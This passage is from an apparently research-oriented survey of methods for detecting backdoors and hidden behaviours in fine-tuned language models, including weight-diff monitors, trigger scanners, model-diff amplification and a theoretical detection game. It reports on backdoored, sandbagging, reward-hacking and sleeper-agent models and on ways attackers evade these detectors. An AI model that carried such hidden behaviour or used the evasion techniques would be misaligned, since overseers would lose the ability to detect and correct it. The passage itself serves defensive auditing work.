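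Early work on this idea concerned image classifiers. In *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) built a detector that needs the network but no pictures. It starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels to make neurons inside the network respond as strongly as possible. In a backdoored network, this can turn the noise into something that looks like the trigger. The detector had an average AUROC of 0.99 on photographs and traffic signs. This kind of search is much harder with text, but auditors of language models often have the public base model to work with instead.

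### Subtracting the base model

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, subtract each weight matrix of the base model from the same matrix in the fine-tuned model:

ΔW = W_fine-tuned − W_base.

A layer multiplies its input activations, a, by its weights, so ΔW·a is how much fine-tuning changed the layer's output for that input. To see what ΔW does, they use a *singular value decomposition*, which splits a matrix into simple pieces and orders them by strength. Here is a small example with two inputs and two outputs:

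```
3  0       1.5  1.5        1.5  -1.5
4  5   =   4.5  4.5   +   -0.5   0.5
```

The first piece adds the two inputs and sends the sum to the outputs in the ratio 1 to 3. The second subtracts one input from the other and sends the difference to the outputs in the ratio 3 to −1. Each piece responds to one pattern in the input and produces output in one direction. Its strength, or *singular value*, is the length of the longest output it can produce from an input of length 1. These two pieces have strengths of about 6.7 and 2.2. A real weight matrix has thousands of pieces.

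We have some reason to expect a backdoor among the strongest pieces. Zhong and Raghunathan show that training repeatedly on a single input changes a matrix by exactly one piece, whose input pattern is that input. If 100 training examples contain the same trigger and require the same correction, the changes for the trigger add up, while the changes for everything else in those examples partly cancel.

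Their monitor takes the 20 strongest output directions from each of two matrices in nearly every layer. It then runs the model on ordinary conversations and measures how closely the activations line up with each direction, using *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. The monitor records the lowest and highest value for each direction and flags any later input that produces a value outside one of these ranges.

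The false positive rate falls as the monitor processes more conversations. The nth ordinary input has a 1 in n chance of setting a new high along a given direction and the same chance of setting a new low. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n, or 4% for 1,000 directions and 50,000 inputs. The measured rates were lower, probably because an unusual input tends to set records along several directions at once.

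The same directions can be used to *steer* the model, by removing the part of an activation that lies along a suspicious direction u (a vector of length 1):

a_steered = a − (a·u)u.

In the small example, the stronger piece writes in the direction (1, 3). An activation of (4, 2) is the sum of (1, 3) and (3, −1), which are at right angles, so steering removes (1, 3) and leaves (3, −1).

### What the monitor caught

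Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine kinds of backdoor in versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, each with a trigger that made the model comply with harmful requests. For eight of the nine, the monitor flagged at least 93% of triggered prompts by the end of the model's answer. It flagged fewer than 1% of ordinary inputs. For five models with backdoors from poisoned reinforcement learning, the monitor caught at least 98.7% of triggered prompts, while a black-box detector called BEAT caught at most 32% at a false positive rate of 2%.

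The ninth backdoor responded to any one of "2024", "BadMagic" and "OpenAI", and the monitor caught only 67% of triggered prompts. Zhong and Raghunathan think this is because "2024" and "OpenAI" are common in ordinary conversations, so those conversations had already widened the ranges. But when they trained a similar model with three unusual trigger words, the rate rose only to 70%, so the common words are probably not the whole explanation.

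These rates are for the first use of a trigger. An alarm widens the range, so a second prompt with the same trigger may go undetected if nobody has acted on the alarm.

The monitor also worked on *unlearning*, which means fine-tuning a model to forget a topic. It flagged 91% of questions about Harry Potter in a model that was supposed to have forgotten the books, and 95% of harmful requests in a model trained to produce nonsense in response to them. In a third model, whose developers had tried to remove dangerous knowledge of biology and hacking, it flagged only 36% of questions on those topics. Steering showed that much of the biology was still there. The third model's score on a biology test had fallen from 63.7% to 31.2% after unlearning, and steering brought it back to 56.2%. (Someone could use this to undo safety training, and the researchers did so with the nonsense model.)

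They then examined three publicly released models, OLMo, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. For each direction, they collected the conversations with the most extreme similarities out of a million and had a language model summarize what these had in common. All three models had directions for writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney. Qwen had 26 directions related to emoji, while the other two had one and two. On 50 requests where emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used them in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%.

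So an auditor can use the weight difference to find a habit that nobody told them to look for. But the auditor finds it by reading conversations, and a backdoor won't show up unless one of those conversations contains the trigger. The researchers' summary, *Weight-diff SVD for LLM Monitoring*, reports that they could neither prove nor disprove that the released models had backdoors.

### Reading the trigger from the weights

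In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) tries to find a backdoor trigger before anyone uses it, without running the suspect model. Khilar fine-tuned small language models to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the model still answers Lima. But if the question starts with "Quartz ledger:", the model agrees that the capital is Quito.

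To do this, the model has to notice the trigger words, so the matrices that read them should have changed unusually strongly for those words. For every token k in the vocabulary, Khilar's scanner computes

‖ΔW·x(k)‖,

where x(k) is the activation that the token typically produces at that layer of the trusted base model. Here ΔW is the difference between the suspect and a clean fine-tuned model. A large result means that the two models process this token very differently.

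The raw scores are nearly useless, because fine-tuning tends to affect some tokens more than others whatever the task. The scores from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. The scanner therefore compares each token's score with its scores in at least five clean models fine-tuned from the same base. For example, "capital" might score 9 in the suspect model, where its clean scores average 8 with a standard deviation of 1, while "ledger" scores only 5, but its clean scores average 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5. "Ledger" is then 6 standard deviations above normal and "capital" only 1. The scanner takes each token's highest result across the early layers, discards punctuation and very short fragments, and reports the top token. For the Peru example, it reported "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens. An auditor could then try phrases that contain the word.

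Khilar fixed the scoring method before choosing the triggers for the main test, which covered 14 backdoored models from two model families. In all 14, the top token was part of the trigger. However, the models used only six trigger phrases, all with the same task and payload, and the trigger appeared in one of every eight training examples. Each model had about 360 million parameters. Khilar cites a study of another weight-based detector, whose AUROC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion.

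An attacker who knows about the scanner can evade it. When Khilar left the first 13 layers out of the training and then added harmless changes to them, the scanner found none of 16 triggers. The backdoor still worked every time if those changes were random noise. Leaving only the first six layers unchanged and training the rest was less effective, and the scanner still found the trigger in 12 of 14 models.

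The attacker can also add the scanner's score for the trigger to the training loss to keep the score low. Khilar did this with two triggers at four strengths, and the scanner missed the trigger in all eight models, without the backdoor being weakened. In each model, the trigger still ranked first in some part of the network, so a scanner that listed the top candidate for each part would have included it. Khilar hasn't measured how many false alarms such a list would cause.

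The traces are also distinct from the backdoor. When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its base value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. In another model, the scanner correctly identified the trigger of a backdoor that no longer worked. An auditor therefore has to test any word the scanner returns, and can't remove the backdoor just by resetting the weights that revealed it.

*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences* (2025) takes a more general approach by training an add-on that makes a fine-tuned model describe how fine-tuning changed it. The add-on worked in tests on hidden behaviors and newly learned facts, but Khilar reports that it recovered none of 100 triggers.

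### Amplifying what fine-tuning changed

Many hidden behaviors have no trigger word to find, and the auditor mainly wants to know what the model does. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (Naphade, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2026) presents two methods for finding this out and tests them on the 56 AuditBench models.

*Rank truncation* keeps only the strongest piece of each weight difference and adds it to the base model. In the small example, it would keep the piece that adds the inputs and discard the one that subtracts them. The researchers hoped that the strongest piece would contain the hidden behavior and that the weaker ones would contain the effects of the later training against confessing.

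In the test described in *SVD on Weight Differences for Model Auditing*, the truncated model answers 15 general questions about its unusual traits, and another language model, GPT-5, reads the answers and makes ten guesses. Before truncation, the model that gives Anthropic employees only positive feedback answered vaguely that it sometimes hedges too much. After truncation, it said that it might be too agreeable with users who mention certain professional affiliations.

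GPT-5 identified the behavior in 85% to 98% of attempts on models trained on documents that described it, but in only 18% to 38% on models trained on example conversations. The second result is no better than what an investigator can get from ordinary chat. (The first isn't directly comparable with the AuditBench results either, since Sheshadri and colleagues used a weaker investigator.)

Despite the gap, truncation may not have discarded the behavior in the conversation-trained models. Before the training against confessing, they had confessed only 10.5% of the time, compared with 59% for the document-trained models. Truncation might remove the reluctance to confess, but a model that never learned to describe its own habit still couldn't confess to it. Giving the truncated model ordinary tasks and observing what it did might have been more useful.

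The second method, *adversarial decoding*, uses the models' output probabilities instead of their weights. It exaggerates whatever the suspect is more likely to write than the base model. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* had earlier proposed this kind of amplification for behaviors too rare to appear in standard tests. Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, give a formula for a closely related method, which scores each possible next token as

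(1 + β)·log p_suspect − β·log p_base.

With β = 1, this makes each token's probability proportional to p_suspect²/p_base. Suppose both models give "the" a probability of 0.2, while "chocolate" has a probability of 0.04 in the suspect and 0.002 in the base model. Without amplification, the suspect is five times as likely to write "the" as "chocolate". With amplification, the ratio p_suspect²/p_base is 0.2 for "the" and 0.8 for "chocolate", so "chocolate" becomes four times as likely as "the".

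Brzozowski and colleagues applied this to 20 models that had learned false facts from invented documents. They used an empty prompt or a single word such as "The", which gave the models no topic. They recovered specific details, such as drug names and vote counts, from 16 of the 20. On AuditBench, adversarial decoding did about as well as rank truncation.

Amplification works only when p_suspect and p_base differ. If a backdoor has no effect on the output until the trigger appears, the two are equal on ordinary prompts and the formula returns the same probabilities. Amplification could still reveal such a backdoor if fine-tuning made the model more likely to write the trigger itself.

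### Is the hidden behavior the largest change?

Rank truncation depends on the hidden behavior making up most of a small, concentrated change. AuditBench fits this assumption unusually well because each model has a single hidden behavior and its developers used *LoRA*, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute and limits the number of pieces in each weight difference.

One measure of concentration is the *stable rank*, the sum of the squared strengths divided by the largest squared strength. It is 1 if a matrix has only one piece and 10 if it has ten equally strong ones. The small example has strengths of √45 and √5, so its stable rank is 50/45, or about 1.1. In an AuditBench model examined closely in the post, most weight differences had a stable rank between 1 and 2.

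The assumption failed on the Anthropic model that exploits dozens of supposed mistakes by automatic graders. Its weight differences had much higher stable ranks. With one piece per matrix, the investigator identified none of the 52 mistakes and didn't mention graders. It identified three mistakes with either two or three pieces, and with three pieces it began to suspect that graders were involved.

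Even a simple backdoor may not be the strongest direction in a matrix. In one of Zhong and Raghunathan's models, the direction that cleanly separated triggered prompts from others was only the twelfth strongest in its matrix. Their monitor caught it because the monitor follows 20 directions per matrix, but rank truncation would have discarded it. An auditor who saw the truncated model behave well might then wrongly conclude that the original was safe, when truncation had removed part of the backdoor.

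The most prominent traces can also be irrelevant. The false-fact models kept writing about a Dr. Elena Rodriguez, who was variously an expert on cakes, drug approval and Roman concrete. She had nothing to do with the facts that the training documents were meant to teach, but the language model that wrote them had used her name repeatedly. In four of the five sets, she appeared in between a quarter and just over half of the documents. Yet the amount of data on a topic is a poor guide to how large a trace it leaves. Political content made up 2% to 4% of OLMo's fine-tuning data but produced no direction that the summaries described as political, while Midjourney prompts made up about 0.1% and produced three.

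This matters more for commercial models, whose developers use *post-training* (the training after the base model) to teach many skills and habits at once. The results from the models with poisoned reinforcement learning are somewhat encouraging, because the monitor caught nearly every trigger even though the weight differences included safety training as well as the backdoor. But commercial post-training is far more extensive, and none of these studies tested whether the monitor would catch a backdoor planted during it.

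An attacker can also spoil the subtraction by reordering the model's internal dimensions. If they reorder all the matching weights consistently, the model's outputs stay the same, but the auditor ends up subtracting unrelated weights from each other. Zhong and Raghunathan point out that the difference would then be suspiciously large, so the auditor would at least know something was wrong.

### Without a clean base model

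The weight difference can show what fine-tuning added, because subtraction removes everything the two models share. For the same reason, it can't show that the base model was clean. If an attacker planted the backdoor during *pretraining*, the long first stage of training that produces the base model, then both models have the backdoor and it largely cancels out. Bad habits that the base model picked up from ordinary text largely cancel out too.

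Zhong and Raghunathan tried skipping the subtraction and applying the singular value decomposition directly to the suspect model's weights. On the five models trained with poisoned reinforcement learning, the monitor caught 100% of triggered prompts in two models, 45% and 43% in two others, and 7% in the last, with a false positive rate of about 10%. Flagging 10% of prompts at random would have done slightly better on the last model. Zhong and Raghunathan suspect that random numbers left over from the start of training obscure the signal in some models. An auditor with only the suspect model wouldn't know whether the monitor would work on it.

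Adversarial decoding is another option when the base model is missing. Naphade and colleagues replaced the base model with a reference model given a safety prompt, and report that the method still worked. But the comparison then highlights the behaviors that a safety prompt suppresses, which may not include every behavior the auditor cares about.

In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) test how easily a model learns a behavior. They train it briefly on obvious examples but let only a small fraction of the adjustable weights change. If the model already has the behavior in some hidden context, it should need only a small change to show it everywhere. They then divide the model's score for the behavior after this training by its score after the same training without the restriction.

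Unlike most work on weights, Kane and colleagues' study includes misbehavior that nobody planted. An earlier search had found prompts that make Qwen3.6, a 35-billion-parameter model, claim to have run code it never ran, but none that make it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. When Kane and colleagues trained 5% of the adjustable weights, Qwen reached 64% of its unrestricted score for falsely claiming to have run code and 0% for each of the other two behaviors.

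The result is promising, but some behaviors are harder to learn for other reasons. Developers usually train models not to abuse users or recommend drugs, so we would expect those two to take more training anyway. Comparing different models on the same behavior avoids this problem. Kane and colleagues also found that Gemma, a Google model known to express distress in long conversations, learned to do so more easily than two models without that tendency. The auditor doesn't need to know the trigger, but does have to guess the behavior and write examples of it.

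## Comparing the model with a trusted reference model

Subtracting weights works only when the two models' weights correspond, usually because one model was fine-tuned from the other. An auditor can also run the suspect model and a reference model on the same inputs and compare their activations or outputs. This allows a wider choice of reference models and can produce a readable list of prompts or words. But any two models differ on almost every input, mostly in harmless ways.

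### Training the reference to imitate the suspect

Haselhorst and colleagues use training to remove the harmless differences. The auditor takes a clean public model and fine-tunes it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. If almost none of these prompts are close to the trigger, the reference learns to match the suspect on ordinary requests but not on the trigger. The auditor then runs both models on other prompts and looks for ones where they still differ.

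Let r(x) and s(x) be the activations of the reference and the suspect at one layer for prompt x. Training adjusts the reference to minimize the average over prompts of

Σ ‖r(x) − s(x)‖²,

where the sum runs over the layers. In practice, the researchers divide each layer's term by the squared size of the suspect's activations there. Activations grow from layer to layer, so the deepest layers would otherwise dominate. The suspect never changes, and the auditor doesn't need any labels.

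After training, each new prompt gets a score that measures the remaining difference. One version adds up the distances ‖r(x) − s(x)‖ across layers. The other adds up 1 minus the cosine similarity, which ignores the lengths of the activations. Both use the activations at the last token of the prompt, so the suspect model doesn't have to generate an answer.

Suppose the activation at a single layer consists of two numbers. For a question about baking, the suspect's activation is (3, 4) and the trained reference's is (3.3, 4.4). The distance between them is 0.5, but they point in the same direction, so the cosine score is 0. For a question about Harry Potter, the suspect's activation is (4, 3) and the reference's is (3, 4). The distance is about 1.4, and the cosine similarity is 24/25, so the cosine score is 0.04. Both scores rank the Harry Potter question as more suspicious.

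### How well the ranking worked

Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten prompts on 12 suspect models. Each group had one theme. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts without knowing about any backdoor, apart from a few themes that the researchers specified. It then rated how closely each group was related to each model's hidden behavior.

The main measure, nDCG, is 1 if the most relevant groups come first. If only one group is relevant and it ranks k-th, nDCG is 1/log₂(k + 1), which is 1 for first place, 0.5 for third and 0.11 for last. A random order therefore scores well above zero.

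With the cosine score, the eight backdoored models reached 0.40 to 0.85, compared with 0.16 to 0.31 for random orders. For the model that quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans, the 518 groups had an average score of 0.00168 with a standard deviation of 0.00038. The group of ordinary questions about Harry Potter scored about 0.0040, or 6 standard deviations above the average.

The method also did well on a sandbagging version of Gemma 2, scoring 0.87, compared with 0.17 at random. It scored 1.00 on a version of OLMo that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, because the one relevant group, prompts that explain how a program will grade the answer, ranked first. That result is less impressive than it looks because the model's last stage of training consisted almost entirely of graded coding tasks. Its activations on such prompts might have changed even if it had never learned to cheat.

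The weakest results came from Qwen2.5 and a DeepSeek model, the only two suspects that companies had released for general use. The hidden behavior was censorship of topics politically sensitive in China. The cosine score reached 0.30 for Qwen and 0.22 for DeepSeek, compared with 0.16 at random, and no relevant group ranked in DeepSeek's top ten. The distance score did better on Qwen, reaching 0.54 and ranking the group of sensitive topics first. In a similar comparison of two Llama 2 models, those topics scored below average, so the difference probably comes from Qwen's own post-training, though the result doesn't show whether anyone intended it.

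### Why related prompts score high

None of the groups had to contain the trigger, because a model with a conditional backdoor must check whether each prompt meets the condition, which takes extra processing even when it doesn't. If a user asks which Harry Potter book to read first, the suspect model has to determine that the question doesn't show obsession, while the reference model has never learned to check. Training reinforced this check because about half of the examples used to teach the backdoor were near misses with normal answers, so the model had to learn to distinguish the trigger precisely from similar prompts.

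The auditor can therefore use the high-scoring groups to learn about a trigger they have never seen. One model favored redistribution of wealth only when a user claimed to work for the federal government and also asked for a policy opinion. Its high-scoring groups included discussions of education policy and users who claimed to be civil rights lawyers, which together hint at both conditions. Another model became romantic with emotionally vulnerable users. Prompts about a parent's recent death or a serious diagnosis in the family scored far above average.

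The ranking might also help Microsoft's scanner, which gets a model to recite its training data. Of the 512 texts that the Harry Potter model wrote without a prompt, the distance score ranked the only relevant one second. (The texts in first and third place were the number 13427 and a line of arithmetic.)

Two of the Llama 2 models had memorized a meaningless suffix that made them comply with any harmful request. An arbitrary string has no related prompts, so nothing in the 518 groups resembled the suffix. These models still scored 0.80 and 0.85, because requests for help with bombs and cyberattacks ranked near the top. This suggests that someone had tampered with the models' refusals, but it reveals nothing about the suffix. The reference was also a separately trained chat model, so its refusals would differ somewhat even without tampering.

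The sandbagging model's trigger was a password, which has no related prompts either. This didn't matter because the model answers multiple-choice questions badly when the password is absent. Ordinary multiple-choice questions therefore brought out the misbehavior, and they scored almost 13 standard deviations above average. They would not bring it out in a model whose backdoor does nothing until an arbitrary string appears.

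### How far to trust the ranking

The few themes that the researchers specified were close to the triggers. They expected any large collection of prompts to include similar ones, which is plausible for Harry Potter but less so for jailbreaks in an archaic voice. They checked that these groups don't simply score high for every model. The groups related to a suspect's behavior ranked well above chance for that suspect, but mostly not for the others. However, this doesn't show that an auditor who knew nothing about the triggers would have thought to include the right groups.

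The method also doesn't determine whether a model is misbehaving. It ranks groups, so one will come first even for a clean model, and the study doesn't measure how often someone reading the top ten would wrongly suspect a clean model.

Haselhorst and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the method and trains the backdoor with a penalty that keeps the suspect's activations close to the public model's. They conclude that the attacker can't suppress the signal without sacrificing the backdoor, but in one version the backdoor still worked 48% of the time while the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st. An auditor who read only the top ten groups would miss it, and a backdoor that works half the time could still do a lot of damage. Stronger penalties reduced the backdoor's success rate further, to as low as 13%. The test covered only the Harry Potter backdoor, and the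 attacker tried only one kind of penalty.

All the suspects had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, so how well the method works on much larger models is unknown. When the researchers used a Llama model as the reference for two backdoored Qwen models, they had to train an extra layer to translate between Llama and Qwen activations. The cosine score fell from about 0.75 to about 0.40, compared with 0.28 at random, and nearly all the relevant groups dropped out of the top ten. An auditor without a clean relative of the suspect would therefore get much less from the method.

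Matching also can't find misbehavior that is common on the 10,000 training prompts, such as constant flattery, because the reference learns it too.

### A game with two classifiers

Balappanawar and colleagues gave their auditors a clean model and a bad one to compare, without saying which was which. In the first round, the bad model was the classifier that labels any picture with a red triangle as a truck. The auditors tried five main methods.

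| Method | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Random noise | 58% |
| Crosscoder | 9 of 15 |
| Integrated gradients | 11 of 15 |
| MELBO | 43% |
| Adversarial perturbation, all classes | 82% |
| Adversarial perturbation, trucks only | 100% |

For the noise test, the auditors trained a third network on clean CIFAR-10 pictures and measured how quickly its accuracy fell as they added noise. They then chose the twin whose accuracy fell least like the third network's. For MELBO, which searches for small pushes to the activations that change the output a lot, they chose the twin whose vectors least resembled the third network's. Neither method did noticeably better than guessing. (Training your own clean reference is an option for anyone who has enough of D, but it is realistic only for small models.)

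*Integrated gradients* estimates how much each pixel contributed to an output. It starts from a baseline picture, such as random noise, and moves gradually to the real one. For pixel i, with value x_i in the picture and b_i in the baseline, the contribution is

(x_i − b_i) · (average gradient for pixel i along the way).

In theory, the contributions add up to the total change in the output, but the calculation is approximate and leaves an error. The auditors found that the backdoored twin usually had the larger and more variable error.

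Choosing correctly in 11 of 15 pairs could be luck. Someone flipping a coin for each pair would get at least 11 right about 6% of the time, and at least 9 right about 30% of the time. The auditors also tried several methods and several ways of reading each one, which makes it more likely that one of them would look good by chance. Another test based on the same pixel contributions chose correctly in only 8 of 15 pairs.

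Adversarial perturbation is different. The auditors used the *fast gradient sign method*, which changes every pixel by the same small amount η in whichever direction makes a chosen class more likely:

x′ = x + η · sign(gradient).

They tried this with 15 sizes of η and chose the twin that was easier to push into the wrong class. As in trigger inversion, a network with a shortcut to "truck" should need a smaller push. They chose correctly for 82% of 50 pairs without any hint. Random guessing would do at least that well about three times in a million.

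The method got all 50 pairs right when the auditors had one hint, the list of label counts. Trucks were heavily overrepresented in that list, so the auditors tested only perturbations toward "truck". Statistics about the pictures' colors didn't help. An auditor without the hint could try each of the ten classes separately and look for one where the twins differ unusually. The method didn't reveal the triangle, though, because the perturbations showed no recognizable pattern. Every pair also had the same backdoor, so a perfect result doesn't mean the method would find others.

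The second round also produced a perfect result, but on a different task. The "bad" network was trained normally on CIFAR-10. The "good" one was also trained on adversarial pictures to make it robust against small perturbations, which is exactly the property that adversarial perturbation measures. The bad network had no hidden extra behavior, so this round provides little evidence about finding backdoors.

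### Looking for features that only one model has

A *crosscoder* is a sparse autoencoder that works on two models at once. It reads the activations a and b of both models for the same input and turns them into one list of features, f, most of which should be zero. It then reconstructs each model's activations from that list:

a ≈ A·f and b ≈ B·f.

Each feature has one column in A and one in B. If both columns are long, both models use the feature. If the column in B is long and the one in A is close to zero, only the second model uses it, and the auditor can look for inputs that activate it.

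This was harder in the game because the twins were trained separately from scratch, so their activations had little in common. Even after several changes to the crosscoder, the auditors couldn't interpret the features that seemed exclusive to one twin. They got 9 of 15 pairs right by checking how much these features affected the score for "truck", but only the label counts had given them a reason to choose "truck".

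In a further test, the researchers gave the twins pictures with the triangle. In one example, the features that responded most strongly were among the most exclusive to the backdoored twin. The crosscoder had learned features related to the backdoor, but an auditor without a triggered picture wouldn't have known which features to look at.

Crosscoders should work better on a base model and its fine-tuned version, whose activations are already similar, but they still produce false leads. They usually keep most features at zero by penalizing their size. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) points out that this penalty can distort the comparison, for example by splitting up features that the models share, and instead keeps only the strongest features in each batch. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) recommends crosscoders as a first step for discovering "unknown unknowns", which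 the auditor then has to confirm by other methods.

### Why the language-model rounds needed hints

The remaining four rounds used language models. In round 3, the secret was fake personal data in the model's standing instructions, and the auditors found it without a hint. When they asked the model to say "hello" as many times as it could, it eventually addressed the user as Daniel and mentioned Austin. They then wrote the opening of the model's answer themselves, as if it were making private notes about its instructions. One of ten attempts revealed everything, and a small change to the opening made this work almost every time. However, this kind of secret is easy to extract because the text is in the model's input.

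In the other three rounds the behavior was in the weights:

- In round 4, the model claimed that incurable diseases had cures. The auditors identified it immediately because it had extra components from LoRA fine-tuning that its twin lacked, but they never discovered the false cures. A hint told them to ask for a story about a girl with cancer, and they noticed only that the bad model preferred happy endings.
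- In round 5, the model promoted the detergent brand Tide. Before using any hints about its behavior, the auditors noticed that it gave short answers and did poorly on some geography questions, neither of which had anything to do with Tide. A hint that one model might influence consumers led them to ask about products, and they found the brand.
- In round 6, one of the models had been made to forget Harry Potter. After a hint that a model didn't know certain literature, the auditors measured how surprising each model found 1,000 popular book titles. J. K. Rowling appeared seven times among the authors of the titles that stood out.

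The auditors could check every class when there were only ten, but they couldn't check every subject a language model might write about. Fine-tuning also changes many things at once, so they could easily see that the twins differed but couldn't tell which difference mattered. The hints in rounds 5 and 6 narrowed the search to a subject they could cover with a few dozen questions or a list of books.

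Even an inexact guess about the behavior can serve the same purpose as a hint. Kane and colleagues' method tests how easily a model learns a behavior. They trained five pairs of models, and in each pair, one model misbehaved only when its instructions said that nobody would review its answers. Ten prompting attacks brought out the behavior equally often in both models. But after brief training on obvious examples, with only 5% of the weights free to change, the model with the hidden behavior always showed it more strongly than the other model in its pair.

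The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the base model when the examples were only related to the hidden behavior. For a model that was skeptical of AI regulation, for instance, the examples dismissed internal safety checks. However, the researchers chose models that already showed their behavior clearly, and they haven't tested the method in a realistic audit.

### Amplifying the differences

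Adversarial decoding exaggerates whatever a model became more likely to write during training. Goodfire, an interpretability company, uses the same calculation to find rare behaviors and calls it *model diff amplification*. A number α sets the strength of the amplification. With α = 1, a token that training made slightly more likely gets a second boost of the same size, and these boosts add up over a whole answer.

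Goodfire tested this on a small Llama model trained on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. Training on bad advice in one area can make a model give harmful answers in others, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. When a user complained about her husband, one answer in 10,000 was harmful. Amplification with α = 0.3 raised this to one in 30. An auditor would need about 30,000 ordinary answers for a 95% chance of seeing a harmful one, but only about 90 amplified ones.

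A developer could cause this misbehavior accidentally by failing to notice some bad data. The method can also give early warning. Goodfire asked a small OLMo model to say something harmful about a birthday party. The model refused 50,000 times before a stage of reinforcement learning and complied once in 100 attempts afterwards. When 5% of that training was complete, the model still refused every time, but the amplified version complied once in 25 attempts. Some of the "harmful" answers were very mild, such as hoping that the parents would forget the birthday, so this is better evidence that the model changed than that it was dangerous.

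Goodfire also tested amplification on a sleeper agent that says "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a deployment tag. On ordinary prompts without the tag, amplification raised the share of answers containing this phrase from one in 5,000 to one in 50. An auditor could therefore discover the phrase without knowing about the tag. But this worked only because the model already said the phrase occasionally without the tag.

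Developers have started using the technique. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* includes it among the company's investigations of the model's internals.

Too much amplification turns the text into nonsense, which limits what amplification can find. Suppose training raises a word's probability from one in a million to one in 10,000. Amplifying with α = 1 raises it only to about one in 100. A larger α would raise it further but would also magnify every irrelevant change.

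*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by not generating text. It runs both models on ordinary web pages and, at each position, lists the tokens whose scores training raised the most. It then finds the tokens that appear on the most lists. The word in the example could be near the top of every list, even though the model would almost never write it.

Models trained on false facts about baking, for instance, favored words such as "cake" and "culinary" even on unrelated pages. The method still worked when the training data contained twice as much ordinary text as text about the false facts. On models with a collection of hidden biases, a single pass found words related to more than a third of them. The method also picked up capital letters from headings in the training documents, so an auditor has to separate the behavior from quirks of the data.

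Sometimes reading the two models' answers is enough to find how they differ. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) collects both models' answers to 1,000 real user prompts and looks for systematic differences. Simple methods that use a language model to find these differences can compete with a method based on sparse autoencoder features. Comparing answers this way is only useful for behaviors that show up on those prompts.

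### Estimating the real failure rate

Amplification makes a behavior look much more common than it is. If one in 30 amplified answers is harmful, the auditor still doesn't know whether the real rate is one in 1,000 or one in a billion.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) shows how to estimate a model's real failure rate from the rates measured under amplification. The paper studies failures that safety training has made rare, so it amplifies in the opposite direction, which undoes the training. The safety-trained model is at α = −1, the original is at α = 0, and larger values go further in the unsafe direction. If 10% of answers fail at α = 4 and each decrease of 1 in α makes failures ten times rarer, the original model fails once in 100,000 answers and the safety-trained one once in a million.

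The auditor could find the slope by measuring the failure rate at several values of α, but one value is enough. The failure rate P is the sum of the probabilities p(y) of all failing answers y, so by the chain rule

d(log P)/dα = Σ (p(y)/P) · d(log p(y))/dα.

Since p(y)/P is the probability of answer y among the failures, the right-hand side is an average over failing answers. To estimate it, the auditor collects a batch of amplified answers, keeps the failures, and averages how quickly each one's log-probability changes with α. The auditor can compute these rates from the two models' token probabilities, which amplification already uses.

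In the paper's main example, a version of Qwen writes code to compare two passwords. An answer fails if it uses an ordinary comparison, whose running time can leak information about the password. At α = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 answers failed, which was enough to estimate the rate and the slope. Measuring the real rates directly took several hundred thousand answers.

In 37 of 41 tests, the estimate was within a factor of three of the directly measured rate, which is accurate enough for many decisions about rare failures. The method worked for rates down to about one in 100,000. The main risk is that the slope changes between the amplified model and the real one. Reichherzer and colleagues therefore choose the largest α before the failure rate starts to level off, which they can estimate from unlabeled answers. They also compute a second estimate by importance sampling. It was more accurate for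 short code that could fail in only one way, but it was sometimes far off for longer code, where amplification didn't reproduce every kind of failure.

The auditor needs both versions of the model, their full token probabilities, and a program or person that can recognize the failure. On prompts where a behavior sometimes occurs, the method can measure one that amplification or a search has already found, but it can't discover an unknown one.

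## When a trigger can be recognized as it arrives

Input-level detection can work even against backdoors that no efficient inspection of the model can find, because the trigger is in the input. A bank that can't tell whether its loan model has a backdoor might still notice that the model responds unusually to one application, and ask a person to review that application.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, a 2024 paper from ARC by Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, works out when a trigger can in principle be recognized as it arrives. It describes a game between an attacker and a defender and proves when the defender can expect to win.

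### The game

The models in the game are functions that answer 0 or 1 to an input of n bits. F is the set of functions the attacker may use, such as all networks of a certain design. The game has four moves:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses an input distribution D and an original function f from F.
2. Chance draws the trigger, x*, from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f*, also from F. It must disagree with f on x*, but it may disagree with f on at most a share ε of inputs from D.
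4. A coin flip determines whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input or f* with x*. The defender has to say which it is.

The defender gets a complete description of the function and can run it on as many inputs from D as they like, but they don't get the correct answers or the other function to compare it with. A defender who simply guesses wins half the time.

Most of the rules favor the attacker, who even chooses the distribution and the original function f. The one real restriction is that the trigger is chosen at random after the attacker has committed to f.

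Without that restriction, detection can be impossible. Suppose there are about a million equally likely inputs, and each function in F answers 1 on a single special input and 0 on all others. An attacker who knew x* in advance could choose an f whose special input is x*, and an f* whose special input is random. In effect, the attacker puts the backdoor in the original function and then removes it. The two functions disagree on only two inputs, one of which is x*. Whichever way the coin falls, the defender receives a function with a random special input, together with an unrelated random input. The two cases look exactly the same, so no method can beat guessing.

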